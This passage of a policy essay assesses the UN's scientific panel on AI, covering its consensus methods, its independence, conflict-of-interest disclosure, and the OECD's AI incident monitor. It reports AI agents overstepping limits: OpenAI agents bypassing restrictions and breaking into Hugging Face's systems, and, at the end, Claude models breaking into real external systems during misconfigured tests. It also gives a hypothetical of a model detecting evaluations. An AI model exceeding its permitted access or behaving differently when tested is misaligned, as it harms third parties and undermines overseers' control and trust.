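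The Panel did, however, report disagreement between studies. It presented the American job figures alongside the Danish ones, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years alongside a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. So the report mostly doesn't smooth over disagreement in the literature, but it does smooth over disagreement among the Panel's members. The Panel could easily fix this by attaching a confidence level to each main finding and adding a short note wherever several members dissent.

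A consensus report can also hide a choice in how it defines AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced how official definitions have changed. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024. The UN Panel then removed it again, along with any mention of objectives, and wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording, apparently meant to be neutral, ended up political because it leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies relying on the report will repeat the omission.

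The definition does omit this, but the rest of the report does much to correct it. The Panel wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from AI in public information, which Salvaggio quotes with approval. It also described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and noted that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The objection would be serious if legislators copied the definition and ignored the rest of the report. They might do so, since the EU's definition closely follows the OECD's.

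Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a related complaint about the Panel's September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. They asked why the Panel had picked this incident. In their view, the brief treats a failure of secure design and oversight as a puzzle about the model's goals, which shifts blame from the company to its software. They would rely on corporate liability, which doesn't require a theory about machines escaping control.

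The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had anticipated part of this. In its press release, it described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", then raised its graver worry that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless with a system that also pursues the wrong goal. The brief also discusses civil liability and the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the choice of topic needed a public justification. The resolution lets the Panel write briefs "as it deems necessary", and the Panel began with the subject for which its co-chair is best known.

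Tucker and colleagues also object to how the brief deals with extinction. The Panel wrote that some experts find such outcomes plausible and others dismiss them, and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. Tucker and colleagues call this a "presumed neutral position". The Panel's statement is accurate, but it doesn't show how expert opinion is distributed. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over our future. Such a survey is a poor guide to the risk itself, but citing it would have given readers more information about expert opinion than "some" and "others" did.

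Governments also have reason to give agreement between the Panel and the International AI Safety Report less weight than two separate confirmations, because the two are not fully independent. The Panel took the evidence dilemma from the Report's 2026 edition, which it also cites for several other claims. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel.

### How well the Panel keeps to its mandate

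The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and the preliminary report mostly is, with some lapses. The Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A panel housed by the UN is not the best source for that last suggestion, though it may well be good advice.

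The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) went further in its press release for the report, quoting Guterres urging leaders to act "without delay". Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". The Panel had independently verified very little, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and it ran no tests of its own.

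By September the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had become more careful. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, and leaves the choice to governments.

### Speed against scrutiny

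The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six to seven years, which is too slow for assessing AI capabilities. An AI panel that started work on that timetable in late 2019 would be reporting about now, using an outline that governments had approved before OpenAI released GPT-3. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

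Even a yearly report can miss important events. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions between May and July 2026, so the July report could not cover the breach. The Panel's brief on the breach came out on 21 September, about two months after it ended. The members relied on disclosures from both companies and on an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. They issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the Panel's website will list corrected versions above the older ones. Readers therefore see the text before most of the checking, which reverses the IPCC's order. Another brief, on how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI, followed in November, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

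The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in a hurry, and this led to inconsistencies. The chapter on the economy says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60%" of jobs, gives the year as 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The report also says in one place that the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography are women, and in another that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. The second statement doesn't mention pornography, even though the report also describes dozens of deepfakes of public figures made around elections.

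None of these slips affects a main conclusion, but they matter because a company that dislikes the findings will point them out. One round of outside review would probably have caught them.

The Panel can use both timetables. It can publish a brief on a new incident quickly and unedited, provided that the brief's status is clear, and allow time for review of the annual report. Ten months separate the preliminary report from the Global Dialogue of May 2027, and six weeks of open comment, with published replies, would take less than a sixth of that time. The members have already described the first report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The IPCC can also move faster than its main cycle suggests. Its special report on 1.5°C of warming took two years from the approval of the outline in 2016, including government approval of the summary. Two years is still too slow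 for AI, which suggests that line-by-line approval isn't practical for a yearly report.

### Does government approval make the IPCC cautious?

Each sentence of an IPCC summary needs consensus, so a single delegation can hold it up. Critics have long suspected that this waters down the science. Their best example is from April 2014, when governments meeting in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Some governments feared that the grouping would count against them in the climate negotiations. Several of the scientists involved complained publicly.

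The IPCC's defenders reasonably reply that the figures stayed in the longer report, where anyone could find them. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. The process can also produce very firm statements. In 2021, every member government approved a sentence that called human influence on the warming of the planet "unequivocal".

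When the IPCC has been too cautious, its scientists have often been responsible. In 2007 it projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the scientists thought the models were inadequate, a decision they made before government delegates negotiated the text. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and they fear being accused of alarmism. Scientists on a panel whose reports didn't need government approval would have the same habit.

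Defenders also claim that approval binds governments to the result, but the record is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report.

This evidence suggests that government approval does little to weaken findings about physics but tends to remove comparisons between countries. A climate assessment can lose a few of these comparisons and keep its main message. An AI assessment can spare far fewer, because nearly every finding about the most capable systems concerns American or Chinese companies. If the American and Chinese governments could each strike out lines, the summary might lose the parts that other governments most need. The General Assembly was probably right to leave approval out, even though this makes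 the findings easier for a government to ignore.

### An Oxford council and a conference of researchers

Three months before the General Assembly settled the Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise. A council of states could change a report's wording if two thirds of its members backed the amendment. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds, with provision for noting dissenting opinions. The paper argued that an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by two thirds.

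The main attraction is that no single state could block a sentence. In a council of 40, an amendment would need 27 votes, so it would take 14 states to stop one. But 27 states could also vote a finding out, unless scientists on the AI panel had the right, as IPCC authors do, to refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented makes up 69% of the UN's 193 members. On a council with the same proportions, it could amend a report without any votes from the countries that build the most capable models, and the United States and China would be unlikely to accept the result as neutral. The provision for dissenting notes carries no such risk, and the UN Panel could adopt it without the council.

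In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), AI researcher Rishi Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly machine learning conferences, build this consensus without governments. Bommasani argued that many organisations produce evidence about AI and a few now summarise it, but none is responsible for finding out what the research community agrees on. NeurIPS already brings that community together, and Bommasani suggested starting with small pilots that borrow from the IPCC. Bommasani also answered two expected objections, that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus and that policy is outside the conference's remit.

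Two other objections seem stronger. Machine learning researchers have no special authority on labour markets, child safety or the law, which take up much of the UN Panel's report. Many NeurIPS attendees also work, or hope to work, for the companies under assessment. A consensus from NeurIPS would be credible on how models work but would have little legitimacy with governments that had no part in it.

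The conference could be a very useful source of evidence for the UN Panel, though. Its organisers could ask thousands of researchers a dozen precise questions each December and publish the answers by country and employer. The Panel could then report what share of respondents hold a view, instead of writing "some experts", and readers could see whether AI developers' employees answer differently from other researchers.

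## Keeping a panel independent of governments, companies and its host

The UN Panel could come under pressure from the governments that appoint it, the companies it assesses and the UN, which houses it. A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown how it resists pressure from any of the three. They objected that the Panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists without giving anyone a way to check, though they did not question any member's integrity. They wanted to see members' declarations of interest, an account of how the Panel picks topics and settles disagreements, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN's staff. They are right to ask for the declarations,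 but their argument about governments is mostly wrong.

### Governments

An early draft of the resolution included something close to the channel for government guidance that developing countries wanted and richer countries opposed. According to extracts in a response by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the draft proposed a 40-member Advisory Committee alongside the experts. The General Assembly would elect the committee, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. The final text adopted by the Assembly did not include the committee.

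Both sides had a reasonable case. Countries that buy AI systems they can't inspect have reason to worry that scientists will study whatever interests them. But a channel that lets Uruguay guide the Panel would also let the United States and China guide it, and they have far more staff to do so.

Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states filter the output of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. Public sources resolve most of this uncertainty. The resolution gives governments no right to approve or amend a report, and the Panel says its findings are not subject to UN review. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the members chose the themes of their seven working groups themselves.

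That briefing gives examples of government pressure. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the bloc of developing countries asking whether the report would include "concrete and actionable" recommendations, and China hoping that its recommendations would be practical. India wanted as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks, and the European Union proposed nine topics for briefs. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations, because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized". Requests like these are probably the least harmful kind of pressure, since anyone can compare them with what the Panel later published.

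Governments can't edit a report, but they can end the Panel at the review that opens in 2027, a power Tucker and colleagues don't discuss. Individual members also have their own positions to worry about, because the resolution doesn't say whether they may serve a second term. Anyone who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy the Secretary-General, who draws up the list of candidates, or the majority in the General Assembly that votes on it. Limiting members to a single term would remove that reason without any drawback.

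Each member has promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That legal status also protects members from lawsuits over what they say and write for the UN. In the 1990s Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who monitored the independence of judges for the UN, over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. In 1989 the court had upheld the same status for Dumitru Mazilu, a UN expert whom Romania had stopped from travelling to present his work, but by then his report was about two years late.

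A promise to refuse instructions also does little to make members independent of a government they already advise. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. An adviser can favor a policy he helped to shape without being instructed to. This doesn't disqualify either man, and a panel without such people would know less about how governments use AI. But readers should know about these roles, and the UN's short biographies do list them.

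### Companies

Negotiators agreed much more readily that the Panel needed protection from technology companies. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that they protected it, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

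The Panel has links to organisations that build AI beyond these four. Sberbank, Neznamov's employer, develops the GigaChat language models, and the preliminary report cites an announcement of one of them. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI and quantum software company. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, which he founded to develop safer AI systems. A finding that today's training methods are dangerous strengthens LawZero's case for a different method. This interest is mild, because Bengio held that view before LawZero existed and LawZero is a non-profit, but a count of company employees would miss it.

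The limit of two members per affiliation stops a single company from dominating, but no limit applies to industry as a whole, so 20 companies could in principle have filled all 40 seats. The European Union (2025) set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act, whose experts "should be independent from any provider of AI systems". None of the four could easily meet it. The European panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model, so its members could directly help or hurt an employer. A panel that reviews published research has less of this power, so a looser rule is easier to defend.

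Companies may influence the Panel more through the evidence they supply than through membership. No member's listed post is at OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies supply a good deal of the evidence on what the most capable models can do. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but bases its capability claims on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They wanted the Panel to state how it corrects for this.

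The criticism is fair for some claims and less so for others. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traced the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two of Anthropic's own pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in the Anthropic programme that the second page announced. Mozilla's code is public, so outsiders can at least inspect the bugs it fixed, but they have no similar way to check Anthropic's account. The criticism is less fair for the estimate of how fast AI agents' tasks are getting longer, which comes from METR, a non-profit that depends on developers for early access to models but does not sell any.

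A panel that runs no tests needs developers' evidence, since some of it exists nowhere else, but it can label that evidence. For each claim about a model's abilities, the panel could note whether the developer, a partner of the developer or an independent group made the measurement. This would add only a few words per claim and let a minister see at once how much of a chapter comes from the companies selling the models.

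### The UN as host

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Several UN bodies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for a shrinking pool of donations. According to Oweke, these bodies lobby governments to enlarge their mandates at one another's expense and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments were unwilling to hand the Panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which has its own policy agenda. A draft dated 17 July (United Nations, 2025) included a request for the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN system, and the Assembly kept this wording almost unchanged.

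ODET coordinates the secretariat, under Gill, the UN's technology envoy. The resolution neither names ODET nor rules it out, but Oweke says the governments had a different arrangement in mind. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine of them, including Gill, work for ODET. Three from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. The other nine were rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions. They came from five UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU.

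Tucker and colleagues asked for a firewall between this staff and the science but didn't mention that the Panel already has part of one. According to a footnote in the report, the three drafters answer to the Panel on the content and language of what they write. This sensible arrangement covers the staff most directly involved in writing the text.

It doesn't cover the three communications staff, all from ODET. That gap matters because people who never open the report will read the press release, which is where Gill's exaggerated claim of independent verification appeared. Guterres was more careful about appearances at the launch on 1 July. He left before the co-chairs spoke, "in full respect for the panel's independence", according to a United Nations transcript, but he had already opened the event by telling governments not to wait. The co-chairs could ask for the final say over any press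 release that carries the Panel's name.

The footnote doesn't cover the rapporteurs either, and some of their employers have a stake in the Panel's findings. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had discussed a brief on whether existing AI governance instruments are effective. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is one of the best known of these instruments. If the Panel writes that brief, UNESCO's staff should have no part in it beyond answering questions.

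The ITU is in a more awkward position because it helped review the candidates for the Panel and also convenes the AI for Good Global Commission, which pairs chief executives with heads of state, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Common Dreams reported that Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, would co-chair the commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and that Amazon's chief executive would be a member. The commission's first meeting was due in Geneva the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the Panel. Nothing suggests that anyone has used these connections to change the Panel's report, but the ITU has a reason to prefer a mild report if it wants chief executives to come back next year.

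The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work, and gives logistical, administrative and "other substantive support" on request. Substantive support goes beyond the purely practical help that Oweke says governments wanted. It may have been unavoidable, since 40 people with other jobs had about three months to write the report. Still, Britain was right to ask in June how members and non-members had divided the drafting. A short table of who drafted and edited each chapter would answer that question.

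### Disclosure and publication

The UN General Assembly's resolution requires panel members to disclose their conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. By contrast, nine paragraphs later it asks for voluntary contributions that "are made public in the interest of full transparency".

If panel members declare their interests only to the UN, it can reject a candidate or keep a member away from a topic. Publishing the declarations also lets readers decide how far to discount a passage, and lets outsiders notice what a member left out. Keeping declarations private has already hurt the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2010, after the swine flu pandemic, the medical journal *BMJ* reported that scientists who had helped to write WHO guidance on flu drugs had also taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO had collected declarations of interest but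 had not published them, and it had kept secret the names of the committee that advised it during the pandemic. It spent a year defending the experts. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy.

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a global network of science academies. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* also says that allegations of bias can undermine a study panel's report even if everyone who wrote it was fully competent.

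Tucker and colleagues note that other international bodies handle declarations in different ways. The strictest of the three they compare is the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union.

| Body | Who sees a declaration | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database | The agency restricts the expert's role, and current employees of drug companies can't take part in evaluating medicines |
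| WHO | Staff, before a meeting or report | Staff can exclude the expert from some or all of the work, and usually summarise relevant interests in the report |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The committee can ask the person to resolve the conflict or step down |
| UN Panel | The UN, at nomination and afterwards | The resolution specifies no consequence |

The UN Panel most resembles the IPCC, but it has no standing committee that outsiders can identify. Tucker and colleagues recommend combining the European agency's openness with a committee that can tell members to step aside. This seems right for AI, where so many researchers have worked for, advised or taken grants from the companies under assessment. Publishing interests needn't be burdensome. Their own article does so in a short note at the end, which discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the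 Panel and names their lab's funders.

Ressa gave the fullest public account of the Panel's safeguards in reply to the European Union in June. She said members update their disclosures continually, agree to confidentiality arrangements, and strictly limit who can attend meetings or see documents. They also raise any worries about undue influence, and she described them as very transparent about this "among the panel". Outsiders have to rely on her account of how well these safeguards work. As of early December 2026, the Panel doesn't appear to have published its members' declarations, rules of procedure or a reply to Tucker and colleagues.

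Journalists have started to investigate the Panel's possible conflicts of interest themselves. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and it isn't evidence that any finding is wrong. But the story came out four days after the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, and the Panel had no published declarations of interest to cite in response.

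The UN Panel lacks rules of procedure because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones during the negotiations, Oweke writes. They adopted a vague resolution that doesn't say how the Panel should make its rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, all the member governments together decide how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. The UN Panel has to write its own rules, which keeps governments out of the process but means nobody outside the Panel can enforce them.

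The Panel has at least one rule for handling disagreement, and publishing it would have helped the Panel. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report doesn't explain what happens when members fail to agree. Bengio had told the General Assembly three weeks earlier that each member could review the finished text and refuse to sign off. A refusal could not block the report, but the Panel would record the disagreement at the end. The 40 members all had this chance to object publicly and none did, so the lack of dissenting notes is more informative than readers of the report could have known.

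The complaint about priorities is harder to judge. Tucker and colleagues think that the report puts catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harms, and that this matches the research interests of prominent members. But the executive summary's account of risks starts with child abuse images, harm to mental health and misinformation before turning to catastrophe. Bengio explains the working groups by saying that members chose the "most pressing policy-relevant themes", but he gives no criteria for what counts as pressing, and without them no one can show that the choice was fair.

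### A member who writes about her employer's tests

Suppose a member who works for an AI developer drafts the Panel's passage on how well the company's model follows safety instructions. The model broke an instruction in 100 of the company's 5,000 trials, so she writes that "the model followed its safety instructions in 98% of trials". Her figure is correct, but she leaves out that the company designed the trials and that the model often detected it was being tested, perhaps because everyone at work takes both facts for granted.

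Disclosure only to the UN would change very little. The co-chairs might read her draft more carefully, but a health minister would see the 98% and have no reason to doubt it. If the Panel published her declaration and named her as the passage's drafter, the minister could be more sceptical, although the sentence itself would stay the same. Without her name on the passage, readers couldn't connect her to it from a list of 40 declarations and a report with 40 authors.

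If she recused herself, a colleague with no stake would write it instead and would probably begin with "the developer reports that", which is already an improvement. But if the company never published that its model recognised the tests, the colleague wouldn't know to mention it. The colleague may also go easy on the company out of friendship with her. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members "started as strangers" and were coming out as friends. That helps them finish a report but makes it harder to criticise one another's employers.

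An outside reviewer would probably ask who designed the trials. She might also point out that a model that handles a million tasks a day and fails in 2% of them would break 20,000 instructions daily, which sounds much worse than 98% compliance. Review also catches errors unrelated to loyalty, such as a misread table. But it takes weeks, and the reviewer can't rerun a test that the company keeps private.

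The best arrangement uses all three and still draws on the employee's knowledge. Someone else drafts the passage and sends her written questions, the Panel publishes her answers with her declaration, and an outsider checks the result. The European Medicines Agency similarly allows people whose interests would otherwise exclude them to appear as expert witnesses, who answer questions but take no part in the decision.

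A recusal rule should bar members from drafting text about their employer, its direct competitors and any company in which it has a large stake, but still let them comment in writing. A rule that covered only the employer would be too narrow. When the Panel assessed the breach by OpenAI's agents, its members from Google DeepMind and Meta were writing about a competitor, and their employers might gain from a harsh brief. Tadesse, the member from Microsoft, was writing about a company in which his employer is a major investor, and Microsoft might gain from a gentle brief. His lab in Kenya is far removed from Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, so his interest is slight, but the rule has to work without anyone guessing at motives.

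### Whether industry experts should stay

The Panel could avoid most of these complications by barring company employees, as the European Union does, but it would lose their knowledge. Someone who has trained and tested a large model knows which tests companies quietly drop, what a safeguard costs to run and when a published result looks too good to be true. University researchers often learn these things late or not at all, because few of them have the computing power to build such a model. A panel without insiders would still depend on companies' evidence and would be worse at spotting its flaws. The IPCC has accepted the complications of including company employees for decades. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist at ExxonMobil, was an author of several of its reports.

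The benefit is smaller than it first appears, though. Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, so they may not be free to share what the Panel would most like to know. Not all four work close to the testing of the most capable models. Oweke notes that some of their employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. A member's promise to take no instructions doesn't bind the employer that decides whether she is promoted. Former employees could supply much of the same knowledge with less to lose, but many still own shares, and their knowledge of the latest models quickly goes out of date.

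Four members can't get a finding adopted on their own in a panel of 40. They could have more influence in a working group, since the seven groups average fewer than six members each. Even so, the four are probably worth keeping if they don't work on passages about their employers and competitors, and if the Panel publishes their declarations. If the declarations stay private, the case for the European rule becomes much stronger, because readers couldn't tell an expert's inside knowledge from a company's point of view.

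## Monitoring AI incidents and gaining access to private evidence

A panel member from an AI company may know how its models fail, but one person's knowledge can't replace a continuous record of failures. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the main intergovernmental attempt to keep such a record. It draws on news reports, so anyone can inspect it, but it misses failures that companies keep private.

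### From a news story to a database entry

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. Harm means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how software has applied these definitions since November 2024:

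1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
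3. The models then classify each article about the event, this time from the article's own text. If the articles point to a different label, the event takes the most common one among them.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
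5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new summary, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old. Articles that appear later are likely to end up as a separate event.

The OECD illustrates the third step with an event that the models first label an incident. Three articles cover it, and the models classify two of them as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard by majority vote. This method could easily produce the wrong label. Suppose a hospital's dosing software has a fault. Two newspapers describe the fault and its dangers on the first morning, and a third reports the next day that it injured a patient. Under the OECD's definition this is an incident, because the harm happened, but the vote makes it a hazard. The rule guards against one careless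 article, but it can also discard the correct classification when two early articles lack information that a later one contains.

As of September 2025, all three language models used to identify incidents came from OpenAI, so the OECD relied on an American company's software to classify accidents, including any that involved that company. Nothing suggests that the models favour OpenAI, but the OECD gives no error rate for them and says that it doesn't verify the articles. It could run a few hundred events through a Chinese and a European model, ask people to check the cases on which the models disagree, and publish the results. That would cost little and would answer an obvious objection from governments outside the OECD.

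### Ten entries a day or thirty

The OECD's method page puts the monitor's output at around 10 incidents or hazards a day in a summary table, but at an average of 30 a day in a note below it. The OECD doesn't explain the difference.

The lower figure fits the other evidence much better. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, from Anti-Corruption Report, says the monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, or 11 a day. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, from Help Net Security, puts the monthly count at 435 at the start of 2026, or 14 a day. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,600 entries, including those that predate its present method. The higher figure, 30 a day, would have produced more than 20,000 since November 2024 alone. It may include duplicates that the software later merges, or it may be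 out of date. In either case, about 10 a day is the better figure to cite.

The intake figures are also confusing. An older OECD description lists 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, whereas the method page lists 150,000 articles.

### What a count of news stories can show

The entries vary in kind. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, nine were incidents. They included deepfake pornography sites that New York authorities shut down, fake videos in which a Mexican influencer promoted the president's government, and AI-guided Russian drones. The drones fall outside the UN Panel's non-military mandate.

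The other eight entries were hazards, and none was a near miss. They were a speech by China's security minister about foreign spies, a UN official's appeal for regulation, an academic study, a Meta product launch, an American bill and three stories about warnings from the heads of AI companies. Two of those stories describe the same call to slow AI development, on the same day, so the duplicate check failed. A separate entry about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their controls lists the country as Israel.

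The monitor often records a "hazard" when somebody important has said AI is dangerous, though a minister who sees the word will probably imagine something like a near-collision between two planes. Any government can therefore raise the count by giving a speech about the dangers of AI, which is a weakness in a source that rival governments are supposed to trust.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and others come and go. Because these findings are about media coverage, a theme can lose share because the harm became rarer, editors lost interest, or coverage of deepfakes surged.

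The same caution applies to the overall trend. The number of reported incidents has risen, but the OECD tells visitors to the monitor that they have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This doesn't show that AI is getting safer, though it is a useful corrective to headlines about soaring incidents. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events a day, of which 10 involve harm, and a year later covers 2,000, of which 15 involve harm. The share has fallen from 1% to 0.75%, while the number of harmful events has grown by half. The share can fall just because the press runs more stories about other AI topics, such as share prices. Judging safety would require a rate of harm per use, such as injuries per million medical questions, but companies rarely publish how often people use a system for a given purpose.

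Counting events also hides their size. TIME reported an estimate that, after an update in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A monitor that counts news events might record all of these images as one entry or a handful.

Incident counts depend heavily on who decides what to include. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project in which people review each entry, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor added roughly eleven times as many entries in 2025. Neither number is an estimate of how many AI incidents happened worldwide. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that cases in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents, because many are never made public. A dangerous mistranslation into Tigrinya, for example, will appear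 in the OECD's monitor only if a newspaper that Event Registry follows has reported it.

The monitor is still useful for showing that a type of harm exists and roughly when the press noticed it. An official in Lima, for example, can learn from it that a new kind of voice-cloning scam has appeared in France, and then ask French police about it. It can't show which countries or companies have safer systems, so nobody should use it to rank them.

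### A report form with 29 criteria

News reports of AI incidents often leave out the details investigators most need, such as the version of the model. To collect these details, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a standard form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They gathered 88 criteria from four existing systems, including a database of product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three systems and added 19 that supplied missing details. Officials, users, victims and developers' staff can fill in the form.

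Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name and version of the system and the organisations behind it are all optional. A report can therefore meet the standard without identifying the product or its maker. If ten people report the same faulty product without naming it, nobody can tell that the cases are related, and finding such patterns is the main reason to have a common form. Short forms attract more reports, and the OECD lets countries make more of the criteria mandatory, but the product's name and the date should be mandatory for anyone who knows them.

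There is little evidence that countries have adopted the framework, and no government appears to have made its 29 criteria an official template. Perset and colleagues wrote only that national authorities "are encouraged to test" it. The European Commission said in September 2025 that its draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents sought to align with the OECD's work, which is much less than adopting the form. The OECD itself has been slow to use the criteria. Its *From deepfake scams to biased AI* sets out a plan to let the public submit reports to the monitor in this format, but in September 2026 the OECD still described it as an automated monitor of "media discourse".

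Some governments have passed their own reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The reports are confidential, though from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary each year. An official in Nairobi will learn about such an incident only from that summary, from the company or from a leak.

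### Failures that journalists could not have found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside firm. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and Claude could reach the internet.

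Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. The fourth happened in January 2026, but staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the non-profit evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

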